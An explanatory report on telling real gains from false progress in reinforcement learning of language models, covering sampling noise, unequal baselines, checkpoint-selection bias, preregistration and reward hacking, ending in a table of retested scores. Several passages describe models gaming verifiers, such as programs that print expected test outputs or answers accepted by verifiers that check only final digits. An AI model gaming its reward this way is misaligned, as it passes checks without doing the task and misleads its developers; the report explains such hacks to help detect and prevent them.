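# How to Tell Whether a Reinforcement Learning Run Has Improved a Model: Safeguards Against Noise and Reward Hacking

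## Why a rising score may not mean a better model

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a scoring procedure gives the attempt a reward, and an update to the model's parameters makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. Much of the early work concerned programs that play games or control robots. Developers now also use the method to improve large language models at mathematics, programming and other tasks whose answers a computer can check.

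A score can rise during reinforcement learning even when the model has not improved. The increase may come from luck, an unfair comparison, or the model finding a way to satisfy the scoring procedure without doing the task. In this report, "false progress" means any reported gain that does not reflect a better model.

### One training run, step by step

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection, and reinforcement learning usually comes late in its training. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides most of the training after that first stage into fine-tuning on example answers, fine-tuning towards answers that people prefer, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check of the answer determines the reward. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of language models, introduced the name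 RLVR. Its reward was 10 for a verifiably correct answer and 0 for any other.

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports the settings of a large run that trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Each step of that run starts with 32 questions, or prompts. The policy, meaning the model in training, writes 16 complete answers, called rollouts, to each prompt, so one step yields 512 rollouts. The policy writes each answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It gives a probability to every possible next token and draws one at random according to those probabilities, so two answers to the same prompt differ.

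A verifier then scores every rollout. For a mathematics problem, it compares the final answer, which the model must put in a fixed format, with the known solution. For a programming problem, it runs the code against test cases. DeepSeek added a second reward of equal weight for placing the reasoning between designated tags. Neither reward depends on whether the reasoning is sound.

The trainers use the rewards to update the policy, then repeat the loop with new questions. DeepSeek-R1-Zero went through 10,400 such steps. During training, the trainers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and test them on separate questions. DeepSeek used AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition with 30 questions, and the average score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Luck in sampling does not produce a gain of 62 points, but it can easily produce a gain of three or five, so gains of that size are hard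 to judge.

A run produces two curves, and either can mislead. The training reward shows how often the verifier accepts answers to the training prompts, and the test score shows how often a checkpoint solves questions that aren't among those prompts.

### From rewards to an update

DeepSeek's update rule was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) had introduced. GRPO compares answers to the same prompt with one another. Each answer receives an advantage:

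advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two answers in a group of four are correct, the rewards might be 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1. The update raises the probability of the tokens in answers with positive advantages and lowers it for the others. Most versions also limit how far the probabilities can move in one update, and some penalize drift from an earlier copy of the model.

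If only one of the four answers is correct, the mean reward drops to 0.25 and the standard deviation to 0.43. The correct answer then gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58, so a rare success has a larger effect on the update than a common one. If all four answers are correct, or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Manning's textbook chapter *Improving GRPO for reinforcement learning* explains that an average reward of 1.0 therefore means there is no learning signal left.

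The formula depends on correctness only through the verifier's verdict. If one of the two "correct" answers above were wrong but the verifier accepted it, it would still get +1, and the update would reinforce it as if it were right.

The result of a training run depends partly on its seed, a number that fixes the run's random choices. In *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026), for instance, a new seed changes the order of the data and the sampling of rollouts, but not the starting checkpoint, the training questions or the number of updates. Small differences between runs can grow because the policy learns from its own answers, so an answer it happens to produce early changes what it is likely to write later.

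Testing also involves randomness. A checkpoint may answer a question correctly once and get the same question wrong the next time. Each answer is an evaluation sample. Papers use the word "seed" for randomness in both training and testing, so "averaged over ten seeds" can mean ten training runs or ten tests of a single run. Only the ten training runs can show how much luck affected training.

### Five causes of false progress

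A score can rise by chance. The same checkpoint might solve 12 of 30 questions on Monday and 14 on Tuesday only because the random draws differed. A team that mistook Tuesday's model for a new one would report a gain of almost 7 percentage points. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) points out that a single question on a 30-question test moves pass@1, the share of questions solved in one attempt, by more than 3 percentage points.

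Scores also vary by chance from one training run to the next, and a longer test does not remove this variation. If a team trains once with recipe A and once with recipe B, B may finish four points ahead even though a second run of A would have beaten both. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) describes ten runs of one method on a simulated running robot, identical except for the random seed. When the runs were split into two groups of five, the groups' average learning curves looked as if they came from two different methods. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a similar finding for fine-tuning a 35-billion-parameter language model, where changing the seed made more difference than any change of data or recipe that the study tried. The checkpoint from a lucky run may really be better, and someone who only wants to use that checkpoint can take it. But the run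 is weak evidence that the recipe made the model better or that the next run will do as well.

Testing the starting and trained models under different conditions can produce an apparent gain even when chance plays no part. For example, a team might allow the starting model 3,000 tokens per answer and the trained model 32,000, then credit the difference in scores to training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for language models against official or standardized test results. Most of the papers had substantially understated the starting model's score, and in quite a few cases the trained model did worse than a properly tested starting model. Likely reasons included the prompt format, the program that extracts the answer, and the sampling temperature, which sets how random the model's choices are. A model that only learns to put its answer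 where the scoring program looks for it will score higher without solving any new problems. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) adds other causes of misleading gains, including mismatched budgets, changes in the judge or the prompt template, and different versions of the test data.

Picking the highest of several scores tends to overstate a model's ability, even when each measurement is fair. If a team tests sixteen checkpoints and reports the highest score, that score tends to include good luck, because every score is partly ability and partly luck. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives the standard result that the largest of sixteen independent, normally distributed errors is on average about 1.77 standard errors above zero. (A standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an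 estimate.) If the sixteen checkpoints are equally good and the test has a standard error of 3 points, the winner will look about 5 points better than it is. In the paper's experiments, language models rewrote their instructions and kept whatever scored best. The final score overstated accuracy on fresh questions by 13 to 20 points when the selection used 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it used 256. Those experiments involved no reinforcement learning, but choosing a checkpoint by its score is the same operation.

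Choosing the best checkpoint is normal and harmless in itself, but reporting the score used to choose it as the final result introduces bias. The *Tulu 3* team examined checkpoints every 40 to 100 steps, picked the best on a set of development tests, and kept other tests unseen until they had their final models. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) recommends fixing the choice of checkpoint before any independent test. The same bias arises when a team chooses among seeds, benchmarks or stopping points after seeing the scores.

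Reward hacking differs from the other four causes of a rising score because the reward correctly registers a change that training has made in the model. For example, if a verifier runs three test cases, the model may learn to write programs that just print the three expected outputs. The reward is a stand-in for what the developers want, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) connects the failure to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Automatic checks are vulnerable too, even though they don't rely on human taste, because they are narrow. A check of the final answer cannot distinguish a derivation from a lucky guess with invented reasoning.

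Definitions of reward hacking vary. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) counts any wrong answer that the verifier accepts as a hack. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) defines reward hacking as a rise in the trained reward while the true objective falls. The difference matters because accepted wrong answers and correct answers can become more frequent together. In that case the model has improved, though by less than the reward suggests. Below, reward hacking means any way of raising the trained reward that does not serve, or harms, the goal the reward stands for.

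### Why the causes need different remedies

Random errors make some scores too high and others too low, so averaging over repeated measurements reduces them. Using more questions and more answers per question makes a test score less noisy, and training with more seeds makes a comparison between recipes more reliable. Repetition doesn't reduce an error that always goes in the same direction. If a test uses the wrong prompt format, for example, running it a hundred times gives a score that is precise but still wrong.

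Repeating a run with different seeds does not rule out reward hacking, because the runs still share a starting model and a verifier, including the verifier's blind spots. Moya and colleagues trained a small language model with a verifier that checked only the last two digits of a twelve-digit answer, and all five seeds learned the same hack. The experimenters had made the hack easy to learn by including a hint in every prompt and demonstrating it beforehand. Still, an observer who saw only the reward would have seen five similar rising curves and taken them as confirmation that the model had improved. Arunkumar and colleagues varied the model, the software and the seed, and one of their flawed verifiers did damage in all ten replication runs.

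Moya and colleagues also proved that no program can tell from even a complete training record alone whether the verifier has accepted wrong answers. Their proof compares two cases with the same verifier and the same policy. In one, every accepted answer is right; in the other, some are wrong. The verifier gives the same rewards in both, so training proceeds identically and leaves the same record of prompts, answers, rewards and gradients. The proof assumes that nothing is known about correctness beyond the verifier's output. A person who understands the task and reads the answers adds outside knowledge, as does a second scorer that makes different mistakes.

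A better verifier does not help with the other causes. Even if it never makes a mistake, changing one answer on a 30-question test still moves the score by more than 3 points. The best score among sixteen checkpoints is still partly luck, and a starting model that ran out of tokens still looks worse than it is. An independent scorer also gives an inflated result if the team uses it to choose the checkpoint and then reports the winning score.

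The table lists each safeguard, the causes it works against, and what it can still fail to catch. Two of the entries, entropy and response length, are warning signs from the training run itself. Entropy measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens.

| Safeguard | Works mainly against | What can still get past it |
|---|---|---|
| A decision rule written before training | Selection after seeing results | A lucky run that meets the rule; a hack that the rule's own measure rewards |
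| A fair baseline and control experiments | Unequal terms | Chance, if the test is small or the runs are few |
| More test questions and repeated answers | Chance in the test | Chance in the training run; any error that repeats |
| More training seeds | Chance in the training run | A hack that every run learns |
| Entropy and response length | Reward hacking and unstable training, as a warning only | Hacks that leave both looking normal |
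| An independent scorer | Reward hacking | Mistakes that the scorer shares with the verifier |
| A search of outputs for loopholes | Reward hacking | Loopholes that the searchers do not recognize |
| Verification by outsiders | Selection and unequal terms | Flaws in a test that both teams use |

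## Writing down the decision rule before training

A decision rule is a written statement of what will count as an improvement, made before anyone has seen a result. Researchers call this practice preregistration. *Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) describes it as specifying what you will do and what you expect to find before you carry out a study. The paper notes that preregistration is increasingly common in medicine and psychology, but that natural language processing researchers rarely discuss it.

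Writing the rule early matters because many ordinary choices can change the answer. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of predicting how far a social media post will spread. When the task is to predict whether a post will get at least ten re-posts, accuracy is close to 100%, because very few posts do. When the task is to predict the number of re-posts, the same model and data explain only about 35% of the variation. Someone who tries both can publish the first result and drop the second. A reinforcement learning run offers even more choices of this kind.

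### What goes into the plan

Hofman and colleagues split their template into two phases. Before training, the researcher writes down the question, the data, the metrics and the baselines. After training but before opening the test set, the researcher records the final model, any earlier access to the test data, and any changes to the first-phase answers. The split suits reinforcement learning because a team can specify in advance how it will pick a checkpoint, even though it can't yet know which one that will be.

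The plan below is for an invented comparison, with illustrative numbers. A team trains a language model on mathematics and wants to know whether a new recipe, B, is better than its current one, A.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Primary metric | pass@1 on the held-out test, with four sampled answers per question |
| Secondary metrics | pass@64 and a second benchmark. Report both, but neither can turn a failure into a success |
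| Smallest gain that matters | 2 percentage points |
| Test set | 1,000 held-out questions. Open it once, after the last run ends |
| Baseline | Recipe A, with the same starting model, prompt format, token limit and tuning effort |
| Training seeds | 8 per recipe, the same 8 for both |
| Training budget | 200 million generated tokens per run, including answers that the trainer discards |
| Checkpoint | The highest of 20 on a separate set of 500 development questions. Ties go to the earlier checkpoint |
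| Warning signals | If entropy falls below its lowest value in earlier stable runs, or mean answer length doubles, read 200 answers before giving a verdict. If an independent scorer rejects more than 5% of the answers that the verifier accepted, B cannot succeed |
| Exclusions | Hardware failures only, and rerun those with the same seed. A run that collapses keeps its score |
| Looks at the result | One |
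| Success | A mean gain of at least 2 points, with a 95% interval entirely above zero |
| Failure | A 95% interval entirely below 2 points |
| Any other result | Inconclusive. Keep recipe A |

The smallest gain that matters depends on what a gain is worth, for example whether 2 points would justify a more complicated recipe. Using the same number as the pass mark is strict, because if B's true gain is exactly 2 points, the measured mean will fall below that mark about half the time, however many seeds the team runs. A team that finds this too strict can set a lower pass mark, as long as it does so before training.

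The decision rule needs to define failure separately, because a comparison that is too small can miss a real gain. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained 1,668 models with GRPO for *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* and wrote a plan for each of their studies. Each plan included an equivalence margin, usually 2 points either way, within which they would call two recipes equivalent. This let them report, for instance, that an early gain had shrunk to practically nothing by the time training had used twice the normal budget, rather than only that they no longer detected it.

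The verdicts also have to cover every possible outcome. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (2026) describes a frozen rule with three categories for how a run could end. In one group of five runs, three fitted none of the categories. The prediction failed anyway, because it required the runs to hold on to a good solution and none did. A catch-all category prevents such gaps. In *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), a pre-registered test of language-model agents, any result that is neither a pass nor a clean negative goes into a third class, and the researchers must name what prevented a verdict.

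### Choosing the metric

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, compared four ways of stabilizing the training of a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. The best method depended on the metric. COMBO had the highest validation accuracy at step 40, but it came fourth on highest training reward within 100 steps. GSPO came first on that metric, about 67% ahead of JITTER, and also kept the highest entropy.

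The rankings measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. They also cover different stretches of training, because COMBO never completed the 100-step budget. But someone who chose the metric after training could have declared either method the winner while quoting every number correctly. Verma recommends naming a held-out metric as primary and treating training reward and entropy as diagnostics. This is sound advice because reward hacking inflates the training reward.

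The choice between pass@1 and pass@k can also change whether a run counts as an improvement. In one of Verma's comparisons, reinforcement learning raised first-attempt accuracy by about two points, while the share of questions solved at least once in 64 attempts fell by about three. To see how this can happen, suppose a test has two questions, and the starting model solves one in 50% of attempts and the other in 5%. Its pass@1 is 27.5%, and its pass@64 is about 98%, because 64 attempts nearly always include a success on each question. If training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero, pass@1 rises to 45% but pass@64 falls to 50%.

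Whether that model has improved depends on its use. Someone who sees a single answer benefits from a higher pass@1, but a system that generates 64 programs and runs tests to find one that works would do better with the starting model. The plan should therefore name the intended use along with the metric.

There is a standard way to estimate pass@k from one set of samples. If the team draws n answers to a question and c of them are correct, the estimate is

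pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The fraction is the probability that k answers picked at random from the sample are all wrong. With 10 answers, 2 of them correct, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%. The same samples give pass@1, pass@5 and any other k up to n, and the estimate is less noisy than one from only k draws.

A high pass@k can include lucky guesses. In *Physical Regime Changes Expose Formula Misuse in Large Language Models*, Ran, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models write programs for physics problems in which the usual formula does not apply. When they reran the rare correct programs with new numbers, only about half still gave the right answer.

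### Looking at the results more than once

If two recipes are equally good, a single test at the 5% significance level has a 5% chance of a false positive. That chance rises if a team trains a few seeds of each recipe, tests the difference, and keeps adding seeds and retesting until the result is significant. With five evenly spaced tests, the overall chance is about 14%, and with ten it is about 19%. These figures are lower than the 23% and 40% for independent tests because each test includes all the earlier data. They keep rising with more tests, though, and a team willing to continue forever would eventually find a "significant" difference between two identical recipes.

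The simplest remedy is to look at the results once, after the planned number of runs. A sequential test allows more looks but requires stronger evidence at each. In Pocock's version, a team that plans five looks uses a significance threshold of about 1.6% every time, which keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. The O'Brien–Fleming version is extremely strict at the first look and relaxes to about 4% at the last. Both can save a lot of computing when one recipe is far ahead, but they may need more runs than a single final test to detect a modest gain. Both require the team to fix the schedule of looks in advance, and their thresholds are only approximate when there are very few seeds.

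A team can still watch a run for crashes or runaway answer lengths. Checking results early raises the false-alarm rate if the team can declare success at that point, but not if it can only abandon the recipe.

### Choosing the best checkpoint

The sample plan picks the best of 20 checkpoints on 500 development questions. Suppose all 20 have a true accuracy of 50%. The standard error of each score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500), or about 2.2 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the same calculation as for sixteen checkpoints shows that the highest score overstates that checkpoint's accuracy by 1.87 standard errors on average, or about 4 points.

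That figure is an upper estimate, because the checkpoints answer the same questions. An easy set of questions raises every checkpoint's score, so it does not favor any one of them. If half of the error variance is shared in this way, the inflation drops to about 3 points.

Score inflation distorts a comparison most when one side has more candidates to choose from. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment that compared two systems with identical true performance and varied how many candidates one of them could try. Reporting that system's best score on the same data used to select it inflated the result by 1.5 points with 3 candidates and by 4.0 points with 50. A team that saves 50 checkpoints of its new recipe and 3 of the baseline could therefore create a 2.5-point gap even if the two perform equally well.

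The problem also affects published work on RLVR. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) introduces a new training method and recalculates its results under different checkpoint rules. Choosing peak checkpoints instead of those at a fixed training budget added an average of 1.98 points to the baselines and 1.71 to the new method's variants. The new method kept its main lead, but several differences of less than a point reversed.

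Keeping only changes that score above the current model makes the bias worse when most changes are harmful. Hu and Tang work out the case of a single change that lowers true accuracy by one standard error. If the standard error is 2 points, the change still appears to help about 16% of the time. In those cases, the measured effect averages about +1 point, although the true effect is −2 points.

A team can remove this bias by fixing its choice of checkpoint, then testing it once on questions that played no part in the selection. *PragReST* (2026) gives an example with GRPO. It generated new questions for selecting a checkpoint, removed any that appeared in the training data, and kept the final benchmarks separate. But it scored the selection questions with the training reward, so a checkpoint that had learned to exploit the reward would have had an advantage in the selection too, and only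 the separate benchmarks could have exposed the exploit.

Selecting a checkpoint on the same prompts used to evaluate it does not always inflate its score noticeably. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), the researchers had only 100 prompts for both selection and evaluation. They split the prompts in half in 200 different ways, each time choosing a checkpoint on one half and scoring it on the other. The held-out scores matched the reported ones. In one setting, their procedure chose one checkpoint most often, but they reported another because they preferred its broader answers. They disclosed this, and a plan should require such disclosure.

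Another option is to skip selection and use the last checkpoint, which loses very little in supervised fine-tuning. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* compares the last checkpoint with the one that scored best on about 300 validation examples. The average difference on mathematics was 0.01 points, with an interval from −0.33 to +0.35.

The last checkpoint may be a worse choice in reinforcement learning. *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) compares selection methods on three training sets, and taking the last checkpoint did best in only 2 or 3 of 12 cases on each. Choosing by reward on validation questions was also unreliable, doing best in 4 of 12 cases on one training set and in none on another. A team choosing a model to deploy therefore has a reason to select carefully. Comparisons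 of training recipes are cleaner when they use a fixed point in training. Singh and colleagues used the first evaluation after each run had spent its token budget.

### Testing many things at once

A team that compares two equally good recipes on 20 independent benchmarks, each at the 5% level, has a 64% chance of at least one false positive. Searching over training settings also increases the number of comparisons. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) warns that a large enough search is almost certain to produce false positives, and suggests preregistering either the range of settings or the procedure for tuning them.

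If the team names one primary metric, the main verdict needs no correction for multiple comparisons. If several comparisons matter equally, Holm's correction limits the chance of any false alarm among them to 5%. The team computes a p-value for each of the m comparisons, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real effect, and sorts them from smallest to largest. The smallest must be below 5%/m, the next below 5%/(m − 1), and so on. Once one fails, that result and all later ones don't count. With p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.20, the limits are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, so only the first two results count, although the third would have passed as a single test.

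The correction covers only the comparisons a team includes in it. Singh and colleagues applied it within each study but not across their studies. They treat the gains they replicated as stronger evidence than single results with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05. One gain they saw with six seeds on one model did not reappear with eighteen new seeds.

### A plan and what came of it

In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) used a plan to test whether memory helps an agent in XLand-MiniGrid, a family of simulated grid worlds. The agent sees only a small area in front of it and has 32 steps to find and pick up a red ball. In a pilot with three seeds, an LSTM, which carries information from one step to the next, did much better than a simpler network without memory.

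Before the main runs, Reveron-Fonseca wrote a plan file that fixed the two networks, the task, the training budget, the number of repeated evaluations and the rule for drawing seeds. The plan called for 30 seeds, three from the pilot and 27 from a random number generator with a stated starting value. The software stored a hash of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the text, and would not continue an existing series of runs under a changed plan. When a computer restart and a memory shortage interrupted two runs, Reveron-Fonseca repeated them with the same seeds and kept the partial output. The LSTM succeeded in 84.0% of test episodes and the other network in 58.9%. The LSTM was ahead on 29 seeds and tied on one.

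The effect of evaluation noise in the same runs depended heavily on the metric. The protocol also judged whether the agent in each run had "acquired" the task, based on two consecutive validation scores above a threshold. When Reveron-Fonseca replayed the saved checkpoints with new random draws, this yes-or-no result changed for 8 of the 30 LSTM runs. Evaluation noise accounted for 76% of the variation in that result, compared with 16% of the variation in the LSTM's final success rate.

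A second set of runs tested whether the gap came from memory. Reveron-Fonseca committed to three main predictions beforehand and prepared 64 new maps, which stayed sealed until the analysis was final.

| Prediction | Result over 20 seeds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The LSTM beats a memory-free network of equal size, which receives the current time step, by at least 15 points | 3.3 points ahead (95% interval 0.9 to 6.0) | Not supported |
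| The LSTM beats a copy whose memory the software erases at every step by at least 15 points | 28.0 points ahead, on every seed | Supported |
| A prediction about a version of the task in which the agent sees everything | Not run | None, but still counted in Holm's correction |

The first result was statistically significant, with a corrected p-value of 0.041, but it fell short of the 15-point threshold. Without that threshold, it could have been taken as confirmation that memory matters. The shortfall pointed to a different explanation. The LSTM had been using its memory largely as a clock, since knowing how much time is left helps an agent when episodes end after 32 steps and the reward shrinks with time.

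Reveron-Fonseca departed from the plan by adding another control after looking at 46 of the 80 runs in the main phase, and labelled that control's results exploratory. The plan was also never on a public registry.

### Does preregistration reduce false findings?

There is little direct evidence from machine learning. Hofman and colleagues watched six doctoral students use their template in 90-minute sessions. Several would probably have tried two versions of the problem and kept the better one if they had not had to commit to one beforehand. Another student came to prefer a different way of filling in missing data but kept to the plan. Yet when asked what they would do about a disappointing test score, three of the six described going back to the test set. The study had no comparison group and did not measure false findings, so it shows how a plan can change behaviour but not how many errors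 it prevents.

Researchers who preregister their plans do report failures. Ran and colleagues required a gain of at least 15 points on problem types the model had not trained on. One model met this criterion in three of five training variants, but the other gained only 2 to 9 points. Singh and colleagues tested a rule for predicting when their method of choosing training prompts would help, and five of six predictions held. They note that four of the five correct predictions were of no gain, which was the more common outcome anyway. Researchers who preregister may already be more careful than others, so their record does not show how much the plan itself contributed.

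A team can quietly edit a plan kept on its own computer. Singh and colleagues checked the dates of their 34 plan files and found that 27 were last changed before the first main run. Of the other seven, six changed only in comments, and one gained dated rules for parts of the study that had not started. But the dates come from the team's own file system, so an outsider has to trust them. *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* has a public record of its plan, every amendment and the results, published as a series of commits (saved versions in a code repository). Public commits are stronger evidence than file dates if an outside service receives each version before the runs begin. Sending an outsider the file's hash gives similar protection and keeps the plan private.

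Even when a decision rule is written before training, the code that applies it can differ from it. In *Layered Mutability* (2026), the registered rule required both model families to pass a threshold, but the program returned a positive verdict if any single test condition passed. Every condition passed, so the mistake did not affect the verdict, and the report discloses it. Someone should compare the program with the written rule before the results arrive.

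Preregistration still leaves room to explore if the team labels unplanned results as such and retests the interesting ones. Singh and colleagues formed their rule about training prompts after looking at five settings, and only then registered predictions for new ones. Teams can also change their plans openly. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) lists every locked rule with its outcome, including two spending limits that the researchers raised by amendment. A full plan would be wasted effort while a team is still debugging a new reward, but it becomes worthwhile when the team is about to claim that a recipe works.

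The most serious objection to writing down a rule in advance is that the rule may be bad. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) reports ten registered hypotheses, of which six passed, three failed and one had an invalid criterion. That criterion treated a final score below the earlier peak as a sign of decline. Since the peak of several noisy scores is partly luck, the final score will usually be lower even if the model hasn't declined. A team can catch this kind of mistake by randomly splitting old runs of a single recipe into two groups and counting how often its rule finds a difference between them.

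That check would not reveal a metric that measures the wrong thing. If the primary metric uses the same flawed verifier as the training reward, a model that exploits the flaw will satisfy the rule as written.

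## Choosing a fair baseline and running control experiments

A baseline is the score against which a team measures a gain. The team tests the starting model and the trained model under the same conditions to see whether the model has improved. It also needs control experiments to find out what caused the improvement, since it may otherwise credit a real gain to the wrong cause. A control experiment is an extra training run that changes one ingredient, such as the reward, and keeps everything else the same.

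### How test settings create a gain

The prompt can change a score more than many training runs do. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested several language models on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, then retested them with every answer forced to open with a sentence announcing a solution in Python. The models could not run code and received no training between the two tests.

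| Model | Usual prompt | Forced Python opening | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4% | 64.4% | +15.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.2% | 60.4% | +24.2 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.8% | 15.2% | −21.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6% | 22.2% | −19.4 |

The opening helps the two mathematics models and hurts the two general ones, so a prompt that suits one model can handicap another. Even an irrelevant prompt can raise a score. The follow-up post *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* describes one that raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 19.4 points compared with the default prompt.

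Training can have the same effect as a better prompt. The policy adapts to one format by answering thousands of questions in it, while the starting model is tested in that format without any such training.

The scoring program can also create apparent gains, because it has to find the final answer in the text and decide whether it matches the reference. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports that the extraction step alone can shift mathematics scores by up to 10 points. In one audit it covers, researchers rewrote reference answers in mathematically identical forms, and four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them. If training teaches a model to write "1/2" where it used to write "0.5", a strict checker may score the change as progress. Verma warns of the opposite error, in which a lenient program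 takes the last number in the text and credits accidental matches.

Reinforcement learning tends to concentrate probability on fewer answers, so the added randomness of a high temperature can lower the starting model's score more than the trained model's. Developers often recommend a temperature for their models, and a baseline measured at a very different temperature may be too low.

Worked examples in the prompt mainly help the starting model, because they show it how to lay out an answer. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a method claiming to improve reasoning should at least beat the starting model prompted this way, which requires no training.

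Giving the trained model more attempts than the starting model produces the largest artificial gains. If a model solves each question 30% of the time, its pass@1 is 30%, but its pass@8 is 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94%. A paper that reports pass@8 for the trained model and pass@1 for the starting model would show a gain of 64 points even if the two models were identical. These metrics are easy to confuse because their names are similar. Avg@8 is the average accuracy over eight attempts, so it estimates the same quantity as pass@1 with less noise. Maj@8 scores the most common of eight answers and is usually higher than pass@1.

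A model can also raise its score by attempting questions it used to skip. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* compares models on factual questions. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct skipped 2,492 of them, while a version trained for reasoning with reinforcement learning skipped 63. On the questions that both attempted, their accuracy was almost the same, at 17.4% and 17.1%. Reinforcement learning was not the main reason for the change, since a version with only supervised fine-tuning skipped 76. DeepSeek-R1 also skipped far fewer questions than DeepSeek-V3 (81 against 480), but accuracy on the questions both attempted rose from 27.5% to 34.6%, which guessing on previously skipped questions can't explain. Reporting both the number of skipped questions and the accuracy on shared ones helps show whether a model answers more accurately or only attempts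 more questions.

### Running both models through one script

Running the starting model and the trained model through the same evaluation program fixes most of these problems. In one of Verma's runs, the two test commands differ only in the model name. Both turn thinking mode off, allow 2,048 tokens per answer and accept only answers inside a marked box. Under those settings, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems rose from 81.7% to 94.85% after 250 training steps.

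A team can follow this procedure:

1. Fix the questions, prompt, worked examples, temperature, token limit, number of attempts and scoring code in one file.
2. Run the starting model and the trained model from that file, with the same software and on the same type of hardware, since Hochlehnert and colleagues found that both can affect scores.
3. For each model, count the answers that the program could not read or that hit the token limit. A large difference means that part of the gain is about format or length.
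4. Find the prompt and temperature that suit the starting model best, using development questions. Do the same for the trained model, with the same number of tries.
5. Test both models under both sets of settings, and save every answer.

Steps 4 and 5 are necessary because identical conditions can still be unfair. If the test uses only the training prompt, the trained model has an advantage over the starting model because it was trained with that prompt. A gain that holds under both sets of settings is more convincing than one that appears only under the training prompt.

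A score copied from another team's paper can't replace the baseline run, even if the score is accurate, because that team almost certainly used different settings.

### What re-examinations found

Chandak and colleagues checked seven papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, which reported a score of 49.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500. In standardized tests by other researchers, the model scored about 64%, almost exactly what Shao and colleagues themselves got by forcing the Python opening.

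Another of the seven papers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single example and reported a rise from 36.0% to 73.6% on MATH-500. *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, a blog summary of the critique by Baobao Algorithm Notes, lists an unsuitable temperature and unequal test procedures as the suspected faults. The table above suggests that the baseline was low, since the forced opening raised the same model's score to 60.4% without any training, about two-thirds of the reported gain. A third paper rewarded the model for being confident. According to the summary, the starting model beat the trained one once the starting model could use the usual answer format.

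The critique does not show that these gains were zero, because Chandak and colleagues compared published numbers and did not retest the trained models. After training on random rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 70.8% with the usual prompt. That is 21.4 points above the untrained model's 49.4% with the same prompt, but 6.4 points above its 64.4% with the better prompt. The better prompt might also have raised the trained model's score, in which case the true gain would be larger than 6.4 points. Shao and colleagues maintain that their results hold across different prompts. Other researchers can settle such disputes only if they can test both models, which is why Chandak and colleagues asked that papers release the trained weights and the individual answers.

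*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* retested seven trained models with a common prompt family, the same scoring program and matched token budgets, and averaged the scores from 32 single attempts per question. The table shows some of the 14 comparisons.

| Trained model | Test | Reported | Retested | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 46.70% | 30.94% | +15.76 |
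| STILL-3-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 39.33% | 31.46% | +7.87 |
| Polaris-7B-Preview | AIME 2024 | 72.60% | 66.46% | +6.14 |
| Polaris-7B-Preview | AMC 2023 | 89.00% | 93.59% | −4.59 |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B | Minerva | 47.98% | 39.27% | +8.71 |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B | AMC 2023 | 79.29% | 85.70% | −6.41 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | AIME 2024 | 50.00% | 51.56% | −1.56 |

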